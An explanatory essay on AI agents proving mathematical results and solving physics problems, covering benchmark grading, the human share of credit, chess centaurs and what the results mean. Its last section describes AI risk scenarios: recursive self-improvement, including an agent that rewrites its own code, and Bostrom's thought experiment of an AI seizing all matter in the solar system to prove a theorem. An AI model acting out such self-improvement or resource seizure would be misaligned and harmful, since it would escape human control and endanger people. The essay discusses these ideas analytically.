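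Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough to produce a new answer. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, who helped start the project, spent about a day adapting a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker agents got the answer wrong because they used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

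Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without, and received no hints.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The three-problem gap between Astra and Opus could be luck, because there was only one run. The small effect of web search is more revealing, since many of the problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Astra's answers cost a little over $2 each.

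At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. According to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the researchers then showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra answered that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors, and in each of these cases Astra had been right. The only problem it failed involved some wordplay, and no agent solved it.

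Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it nearly always returns comments. Astra's corrections make the 49 more impressive, but they show how hard it has become to mark such a test. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the researchers would probably have missed it.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, found worse problems in older tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined six widely used sets of physics questions. For four of the sets, specialists reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The question or the official answer was defective in 143 cases, the grading program had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a true error in only 12. One grading program,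 for example, gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it.

Some of those errors were odd. In one case, the model correctly derived the numbers 48, 16 and 128 from a problem in quantum theory, but when asked to add them, it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128.

Correcting the tests raised the scores dramatically, but part of the rise comes from the method Ansari and colleagues used. From one set of 202 questions, they removed 86 defective ones, all of which the model had failed. Removing them would by itself raise a score of 47 per cent to about 82 per cent. They had good reason to remove these questions, but they didn't check the questions the model had passed for defects.

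CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, provides stronger evidence because specialists reviewed 56 of its 70 challenges regardless of how the model had done on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the full set was 32 per cent. It scored 83 per cent on the 56 reviewed challenges when graded against answers the specialists had derived themselves, before anyone changed a question.

AI is already excellent at physics problems that someone has stated precisely. Chandra and colleagues say that some models may have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculation. But they describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. They had told contributors to publish anything important instead of donating it. Physicists normally reach such a calculation late in a project, after building a theory and choosing a question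 to study with it. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Understanding AI that by the time he has something to calculate he is "like 95% done already".

Results on unsolved problems are much weaker. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested models on 82 unresolved questions from mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra did best, with an average of 14 per cent. That figure combines the two fields and depends on judges' assessments of the solutions, but it is far below 98 per cent. Chandra and colleagues have also noticed that when a problem proves too hard, agents rarely find an easier one that is still interesting, as a good physicist would, though they say they can't quantify this.

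### Hours to write, weeks to check

A researcher recently asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and write a draft together. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, the models finished within hours, but people needed weeks to check the draft and its calculations. *AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026) describes a similar experience with the same two families of models. Its author suggests that physicists may start having AI write the whole paper first, and only then do the calculations to check it.

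If a draft takes five hours and a physicist needs three weeks to check it, one pair of models running day and night would keep about a hundred physicists busy. Papers may already be arriving faster than physicists can check them. Understanding AI reports that submissions in high-energy theory to the main preprint server rose by about 30 per cent in the first ten months of 2026. No annual rise in the previous two decades had exceeded 8 per cent. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard thinks the science in many of the new papers is probably solid, but nobody has time to read them all.

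In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation and checking its work. The resulting paper took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. Steve Hsu, who built a published paper on quantum mechanics around an idea from GPT-5, compares AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius". He warns that even doctoral students who use AI this way are likely to produce large amounts of subtly wrong work (The Decoder, *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*).

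Mathematicians can use Lean for much of this checking. Woit argues in *Some Notes on AI* that formal checking is generally irrelevant to fundamental physics, apart from its most mathematical parts. Craig was able to have Astra verify parts of his proof in Lean because he was proving something about an existing theory.

### True of this universe

Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity, a rival to Einstein's, was consistent and respected special relativity, but it wrongly predicts that Mercury's orbit turns slowly backwards and that gravity doesn't bend light. Checking its mathematics could not have revealed these errors because, as Science 2.0 points out, a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours.

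For light that just grazes the Sun, general relativity predicts a deflection of

δ = 4GM / (c²R)

where M is the Sun's mass and R its radius. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate and roughly the apparent width of a coin nearly three kilometres away. Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so astronomers had to photograph them then and compare their positions with photographs taken when the Sun was elsewhere.

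In 1911 Einstein had predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by only the smaller, Newtonian amount. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending at the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russian authorities detained the astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would probably have found that his prediction was wrong. Einstein had the correct value by November 1915.

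Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and their colleagues photographed the eclipse of May 1919 from Brazil and the island of Príncipe. Their two preferred sets of photographs gave deflections of about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds. Another telescope gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but they set that result aside because they thought the Sun's heat had spoiled the telescope's focus. That decision relied on human judgement at the time, and later measurements supported it. Radio astronomers confirmed Einstein's value to about 1 per cent in the 1970s.

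Astronomers used existing kinds of telescope to give Einstein his first confirmation after four years, but Peter Higgs waited 48 years for his. In 1964 he predicted a new particle as a consequence of the mechanism that gives some elementary particles their mass. Physicists couldn't calculate the new particle's mass from the theory, so they had to search a wide range of energies with successively larger machines. They found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. Two teams with separate detectors each saw a signal so strong that random fluctuations would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries.

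If an AI made a prediction like Higgs's in December 2026 and testing it took as long, physicists would learn whether it was right in 2074. The AI's ability to build theories would be the same throughout. This makes a discovery in physics hard to use as a milestone, because confirmation may arrive long after people have stopped using the system that made the prediction.

Explaining known facts is quicker, and physicists give it weight, as they did with Mercury. But Science 2.0 warns of contamination, and points out that an AI's developers may have tried many theories before announcing the one that fitted. If an AI generated a million formulas with values spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, about two would match the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's, 206.768, to within 0.001 by chance. A company that published only the closer match would appear to have explained a mystery of particle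 physics.

Science 2.0 therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which the AI's developers publish a numerical prediction, with its uncertainty, before anyone has the data, and independent experimenters then test it. None of the results in this section comes close to meeting it, since none proposes a new law of nature. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

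### Could an untested theory of quantum gravity pass?

Altman's choice of quantum gravity as a milestone runs into this difficulty in an extreme form. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at around the Planck energy,

E = √(ħc⁵/G)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This is about 900 trillion times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. With the same magnets, a collider that reached it would have to be about 2,500 light-years around.

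Quantum gravity may be testable indirectly. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed measuring whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses, or link their quantum states. Entanglement would suggest that gravity obeys quantum mechanics, but it wouldn't show which theory of quantum gravity is right. Physicists have several candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the evidence to choose between them. An AI that only added another consistent candidate would be doing what people have done for decades.

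An untested theory could still be much better than the existing ones if it reproduced general relativity and quantum mechanics wherever physicists have tested them, and settled questions that other theories answer only vaguely. Strominger and Cumrun Vafa did something similar in 1996 when they used string theory to calculate the entropy of a special type of black hole, a measure of how many internal arrangements it can have. Their result exactly matched Stephen Hawking's formula. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, but the agreement persuaded many physicists that string theory was worth pursuing.

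String theory has changed what many theorists work on, even though no experiment has confirmed it. An AI's theory could do the same. If independent physicists took it up because it answered their questions better than any alternative, that would be good evidence that an AI can build theories, even before any test. The case would also be close to the one Deutsch was asked to imagine, in which a theory comes with an account of why the AI pursued the problem. But the theory would not be a discovery about gravity, because tests might refute it, as they did Nordström's. A company could therefore reasonably claim that its AI had changed how physicists think, but not that it had "solved quantum gravity".

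UDN's *紐時賞析／AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎*, which reprints part of a New York Times article, goes further and states that neither people nor AI can make significant breakthroughs in physics by thinking alone. Thinking alone can't show whether a physical theory is right, but the claim is too strong, because Einstein found general relativity largely by thinking.

### When the AI runs the experiment

AI has begun to take over some of the testing too. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that carried out a whole analysis of particle collisions, from selecting the events to estimating the uncertainties and drafting the paper. In one case they made a measurement nobody had made before, of the pattern in which particles split and radiate after a collision. The data already existed, from a collider that shut down in 2000, so only the analysis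 remained to be done.

At Yale, Logan Wright has given Claude control of the equipment his team uses to study how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. Claude sets the pulses and collects the data. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a single night can produce what would take a person a week.

This would shorten the wait for confirmation most in fields where the apparatus already exists and a computer can operate all of it. It would have done little for Higgs, who was waiting for people to build a collider. If an experiment takes nine years to build and one year to collect and analyse the data, an AI that did the data work seven times faster would save about ten months. Robots may eventually help with construction, but Science 2.0 notes that for now engineers and technicians have to build, install and calibrate the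 instruments.

AI could also shorten the wait by finding a cheaper test. Science 2.0 suggests having AI work out what each candidate theory predicts and sort the possible experiments by whether they could be done in a university laboratory, with a telescope or at an existing accelerator. For quantum gravity, a clever idea for a small experiment might be more useful than another theory.

Wright expects that AI will soon design an experiment that humans can't understand. Physicists could accept its result if other laboratories reproduced it with different equipment and, ideally, different AI systems, since two copies of one model might make the same mistake. They have good reason to insist on replication even when people run the experiment. In 2011 a large team in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team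 later found a loose cable, and other detectors in the same laboratory measured no early arrival.

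## How much of the work was still human?

People contributed to all of these results, but their contributions ranged from months of expert guidance to typing "keep going". Research on a theorem has roughly six steps: choosing the problem, choosing an approach, finding the key ideas, proving, checking and explaining. For the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results, nearly all the evidence about who did which step comes from the participants. Most of them work for AI companies, which is a reason to treat their accounts with some caution.

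### From a toy setting to the finish line

Alpöge chose his problem long before any AI could help him. The Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge also chose the approach, according to his own account, which thezvi quotes. Two quite different ideas had worked well together in a simplified version of the problem, and he wanted to combine them in the real one. He says he "guided us to the right situation" for doing so, and that from there Claude "far outpaced me".

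It is harder to tell who had the key ideas. A Hindustan Times article on the announcement credits Alpöge with finding the chain of theta lifts and Claude with working out how long it had to be, while other reports credit Claude with the chain itself. Alpöge wrote that the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", which fits either version, and the only part he clearly credits to Claude is the chain's length.

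Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement about Stepanov's method, so the human choice of approach may have depended on what another company's AI had just found.

*What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Alpöge has not mastered some parts of the proof, including higher-rank automorphic forms, so he is unlikely to have supplied the ideas in them. But Claude could not write a readable account of the proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge apologised for a joke about the 250,000-page figure for Claude's draft.

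Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or his computing budget, so outsiders can't check this division of labour or tell how far the AI would have got without him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz of Cornell University thought it clear that Alpöge had played a central role. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes him comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

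### Steering ten thousand agents

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down.

The staff also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had shown that solutions to these equations can blow up without any outside force. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

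OpenAI's researchers later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. "Our role was like a bumble bee", one of the researchers, Dan Roberts, says in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The group that found the proof had received insights from other groups in this way.

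OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. If so, the staff supplied no mathematics once the agents were running. The staff mainly decided how to divide the agents' effort among the problems. Navier–Stokes received about 130 billion of the agents' 300 billion tokens. An equal split among the six open Millennium problems would have given it at most 50 billion, which might not have been enough.

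It's unclear how much would have been lost if a program had made those decisions. A simple rule, such as moving agents to a problem whenever an easier related one has just been solved, would have led to the same choice. The staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, which may have mattered more than their decisions about where to direct the agents.

The agents also built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster both relied heavily on the work of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had used it to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force they needed was too rough for the prize problem. The AI-assisted teams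 worked out how to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

| Step | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | Staff, prompted by a rumour |
| Choosing the approach | Alpöge, after an OpenAI result | Agents, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa; staff decided which work to back |
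| Finding the key ideas | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude ahead near the end | Agents, with staff passing ideas between groups |
| Proving | Mostly Claude | Agents |
| Checking | Lean and volunteers | Lean, with GPT-6 Astra writing the formal version |
| Explaining | Other mathematicians, mostly with AI | Agents, in a paper that experts find hard to learn from |

### Credit and the prize

A rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster prompted OpenAI to start work. The pair had shown that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, which did not solve a Millennium problem, and OpenAI recognises their priority for that result. They had used OpenAI's models in their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before the pair released it. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to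 improve its models.

Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Hindustan Times reports.

If the pair's drafts did reach the training data, humans did some of what looks like the agents' work. Even if they didn't, the rumour of a solution was a human contribution. Bubeck puts the computing cost at several million dollars, and a company is more likely to spend that much on a problem if it believes someone has just solved it.

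Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve a great deal of credit, but credit is for work already done, so it is a poor guide to what research would lose without people. If they retired tomorrow, AI systems could still read their papers. The loss to research would depend on whether AI could come up with the next such method itself, and the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle that.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still has to decide about credit, at least for the Riemann hypothesis, since OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

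Dividing such credit was difficult before AI. In 2010, Perelman declined his prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture and said that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had completed, had contributed at least as much as he had. In the Riemann case, the account comes from the first contributor instead of the finisher. He says that he chose the route and an AI did most of the finishing.

### A novice, an expert and a man without AI

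Claude had almost no expert help in its summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents.

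Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* quotes one of Claude's replies: "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." Yet the second session produced the record for the share of zeros on the critical line, and Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism.

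According to the paper's title page, which names Claude as the author, the argument and its verification are Claude's and Sumner "guided the investigation". "Guided" may be generous if he mostly offered encouragement. He did make a real difference, since there might have been no result without his second request. But a two-line script could have sent the same messages, and research would lose almost nothing if such a script replaced him.

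Some of the subagents also showed initiative. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one that worked for three and a half hours. Another copy of Claude, not a person, had told it to develop a particular idea. It found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a result by a method its instructions had not suggested.

Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, then got further. He gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours because it was too complicated and "not human", and turned to the human papers that Claude had drawn on. He noticed there that adding one constraint made much of the difficult mathematics unnecessary.

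Lamzouri's simpler proof gives the same share of zeros, 67.25 per cent. It also shows that at most 11 per cent of zeros are neither simple nor on the line. Live Science quotes James Maynard as saying that Lamzouri "reframes everything in a conceptually clearer way" for specialists. Lamzouri knew from Claude's result that there was something to find in those papers, and he found more in them.

Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Sumner, a novice, in August and succeeded with Alpöge, an expert, in November. Alpöge's expertise may have made the difference, but the two attempts were not a controlled experiment.

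But the two attempts also differed in other ways, any one of which might explain the success. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while Sumner ran two sessions. Claude produced 31 million tokens in Sumner's sessions, about one four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many Alpöge used. The internal model Alpöge used may also have been stronger than Sumner's, and by October he could draw on OpenAI's new results.

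*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes another contrast, which Quanta Magazine drew on the day of the announcement. Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. This suggests that experts matter more on harder problems, but it could also mean only that Alpöge, who had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, chose to stay involved.

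Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft, by comparison, involved no AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he began looking for a proof in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford and worked on it for almost 12 years. He was trying to prove the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Alpöge's theorems cover. Brian Conrad, his former supervisor, had been reading the manuscript for months, and they had planned another year of work. They released the 940-page draft early because they didn't want people to conclude that creative work now requires AI.

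The draft is not a proof yet. Off the Kuff reports that Conrad called it credible and without major gaps, but that Masullo himself said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". On page 522 he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Ravi Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy is sound.

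Even if Masullo's work were complete and correct, it would show only that mathematicians could have reached this theorem without AI, perhaps a year or two later. That would lower the estimate of what AI added, but it would not show that human researchers are still needed. What people added depends on how long AI would have taken without them, and the work provides no evidence about that.

No one can estimate that delay with much confidence either. According to thezvi, Terence Tao said 35 days before the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. If one of the world's best mathematicians can misjudge the date of a proof by more than twenty years, a guess about what Claude would have done alone could also be far off.

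### When 5 per cent is a lot

Suppose that AI takes over 95 per cent of the work in a typical research project, measured by the time it used to take, and that people still have to do the rest. The number of projects a researcher can finish then grows by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

where h is the share people still do, here 0.05, and k is how many times faster AI does its part. If AI is 10 times faster, output rises about 7-fold, and if it is 100 times faster, about 17-fold. Even if AI does its part instantaneously, output rises only 20-fold. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors to a computer.

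Once AI does 95 per cent of the work instantly, the human 5 per cent takes all the time. A better AI model would add nothing if it only did the same work faster. But if people did their part in half the time, output would double from 20 to 40 times the original.

The limit disappears if AI can do the human step itself, even badly. Suppose a mathematician who chooses the topics completes 20 worthwhile projects a year with AI, while an AI that chooses its own topics completes 1,000 projects, of which 10 are worthwhile. Together they produce 30 worthwhile projects, and without the mathematician the total would fall by two-thirds. If the AI gets better at choosing topics and 100 of its projects are worthwhile, the total rises to 120. Losing the mathematician would then reduce it by only a sixth, even though the mathematician still completes 20.

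This example assumes that somebody can recognise the worthwhile projects. If people have to pick out 10 good results from 1,000, the human work moves from the start of the project to the end, where it may take longer. Mathematicians faced a similar problem with OpenAI's October manuscripts.

### What happened to the chess centaurs

Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians see Alpöge's proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines together make discoveries that neither could make alone. The term comes from chess, where teams of people and machines have already become obsolete.

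The world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament was open to any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which positions to explore and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers could matter more than strength at chess.

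The advantage lasted about another decade. At a 2014 tournament, teams of people and engines (chess programs) won 53 games and engines alone won 42, though these totals are hard to compare without knowing how many of each took part. At a similar event in 2017, an engine without a human partner came first. So the human edge probably disappeared in the mid-2010s, nearly twenty years after Deep Blue. Nobody can date this precisely, because such tournaments became rare and strong engines usually draw against each other.

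A rough calculation shows why pairing a person with a chess engine stopped helping. A player rated D points below an opponent is expected to score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. The best engines are now about 650 points above the best people, so the person would score about two points in a hundred games. Someone that much weaker will usually make the play worse by overruling the engine.

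Proving a theorem that someone has already stated is quite like chess. The rules are fixed, success is clear, and Lean can check the proof. Experts may well lose their advantage there too, and they already have little on problems that a model solves from a single prompt. The time between the first superhuman machine and the end of useful human help could also be much shorter than in chess, given how much changed between May and November 2026.

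Choosing what to prove has no equivalent in chess, where players never have to decide which game is worth playing. But chess still gives some reason for caution. Strong players once thought people would keep an advantage in long-term judgement, such as sensing that a quiet position would eventually favour one side, but engines now do that better too.

### Taste

Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, expects judgement to become scarcer than proofs. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, he imagines an AI proving that the square of a number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on forever. Every theorem would be correct, but all of them would repeat the same idea. Yates wants journals to require authors to explain what is new, why it matters and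 what the AI did.

Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* is less confident that judgement will remain human, and warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. It gives a different reason to keep people involved, which is that basic research often proves useful decades later and in ways nobody foresaw. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought number theory and relativity had no use in war. Cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. If AI systems chose all the questions, people might not learn for decades that the choices were bad.

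That is a good reason not to let AI choose the problems yet, but it doesn't show that people choose better. The record of 2026 doesn't show it either, because AI systems had few chances to choose. People picked both the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, and they had done most of the choosing long before. Mathematicians had spent decades learning which questions deserved a place on the Clay Institute's list, and AI companies could rely on that judgment. The list now has fewer open problems, and the Birch test would show whether AI can add good ones.

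### Measuring the human part

Researchers have published scales that describe how much an AI did. In February 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading each mathematical result with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the work was primarily human (H), a collaboration (C) or essentially autonomous (A). The number rates the result's significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough), with 2 for publishable research and 3 for a major advance.

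By the participants' accounts, the Riemann proof would be a C4. The summer result on the zeros is close to autonomous and probably a 2 or a 3. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would be an A4 if passing insights between groups counts as administration, and a C4 if that counts as research.

An older scale, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, covers AI in general. It runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to independent agent. At the expert level the AI leads and the person gives guidance, which fits Alpöge's description of the last part of his work. He led at the start, so a single grade for the whole project would hide the change.

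Feng and colleagues also suggested publishing each result with a card that records the important exchanges between people and AI. Anthropic released detailed transcripts of the summer attempt. A similar record from Alpöge would settle much of the argument about who had which idea, but it couldn't show what Claude would have done without him.

Only an experiment could show how much of the work still needs a human. It would start with open problems that referees had graded for importance in advance, as Epoch AI does. The experimenters would fix the model version, its computing budget, the time limit and the literature it could read. They would then give each problem to four groups: the AI alone, the AI with a novice, the AI with an expert, and an expert without AI. Nobody could publish until all the groups had finished.

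| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI with a novice, against AI alone | Persistence and common sense |
| AI with an expert, against AI with a novice | Expertise |
| AI with an expert, against AI alone | What research would lose without the human |
| AI with an expert, against the expert alone | What research would lose without the AI |

A fifth group, in which a script sends "keep going" at regular intervals, would show how much of the novice's value was only encouragement.

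The experiment would need many problems. Suppose the AI alone solves 20 per cent of them and the AI with an expert solves 30 per cent. With 50 problems, that is 10 against 15, which could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the experimenters would need nearly 300 problems in each group, or somewhat fewer if every group attempted the same ones. At a million dollars a run, each group would cost about $300 million. The experiment is therefore affordable for ordinary research problems but not for anything like Navier–Stokes.

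The experiment would also not measure taste in choosing problems, because the experimenters would have chosen them all. To measure that, they would have to name only a field, such as number theory, and let each group choose its own problems. Mathematicians who didn't know which group had produced which result would then judge how valuable each one was. They would have to look again after five or ten years to see what other people had done with the results.

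## Does a great discovery show that AI is generally superior, or dangerous?

Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that nobody can yet build a car that drives itself anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive "in 20 hours of practice".

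Musk and LeCun disagreed about whether AI is superior to people in general, which is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. An AI that can't drive might still be able to shut down a power grid, and one that beat people at everything might do no harm if it reliably followed instructions.

### From a proof to an intelligence explosion

The classic argument that greater intelligence brings danger comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out his condition that the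 machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's definition requires superiority at everything, but his argument depends only on the ability to design machines. An AI that is very bad at driving could therefore still start the process, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement.

A small version of self-improving AI already existed in 2025. Jeff Clune and a team from Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that proposes one change at a time to its own program. A benchmark scores each new version, and working versions are archived as possible starting points for later ones. Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here* reports that after 80 generations the agent's score on one coding test had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent rewrote only the program around a language model, not the model itself, which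 limits how much it could improve. But it improved without a person choosing the changes, because the benchmark scores showed which ones worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that AI could destroy humanity, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes much larger advances in AI likely. In a post that thezvi reproduces, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI.

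Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons use about 90 per cent, so the material isn't immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce some that is. The material is also closer to weapons grade than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent fissile, and a plant that has reached 15 per cent has already done almost nine-tenths of the separation work needed to reach 90. Engineers can calculate this because every step of enrichment repeats the same operation on the same material, but nobody can make a similar calculation of how far AI has to go from proving theorems to building its own successor.

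Yudkowsky also wrote that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the canary for three decades. The older examples only partly support this. In December 2024 he had asked his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, since the news was bound to come. He named the event in advance as a shock people should expect, but he didn't specify which dangerous ability it would reveal.

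Earlier writers on AI risk used the Riemann hypothesis in a disaster scenario that may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and to do so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces one version to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). According to Understanding AI, Nick Bostrom made the scenario famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

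Bostrom's example is about a badly specified goal. He assumes that the AI can rebuild the solar system, and the danger comes from a request that sets no limit on the means. A request for as many digits of π as possible would create the same danger. The scenario is also less likely if the proof is easy for the AI, since it would have little reason to seize more computers. An actual proof is therefore no evidence that Bostrom's scenario has become more likely.

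### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, thinks mathematics is easy for AI because the goal is clear and people can state it to a computer. He told Bulgarian National Television that if they ask for a beautiful poem instead, the exact goal isn't clear.

How quickly answers can be checked affects how fast a system can learn. An independent checker needed less than 28 minutes for the full 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so one computer could check about 50 attempts of that size in a day, and far more of ordinary length. A five-year medical trial produces one result, which may be ambiguous. Understanding AI suggests that we could end up with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

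Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws the opposite conclusion. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he considers the proof the greatest intellectual feat in history, harder than anything in nearly every other field. He thinks AI research is less demanding, so he expects the models to automate it. In his view, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still keep AI from outperforming the best people in every field.

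Wang's argument assumes that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can do the hardest can do all the rest. This is roughly true of people, because human abilities tend to go together. A mathematician commenting on the newsletter amistrongeryet pointed out that a person who settled a major conjecture would have shown judgement, insight and the ability to learn along the way, but allowed that AI might succeed by more brute-force methods, as it did in chess.

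AI's abilities are uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. A system may excel at some hard tasks and fail at tasks that people find easy. So we have to measure how far success in mathematics carries over to other tasks, since we can't infer it from how hard the mathematics was.

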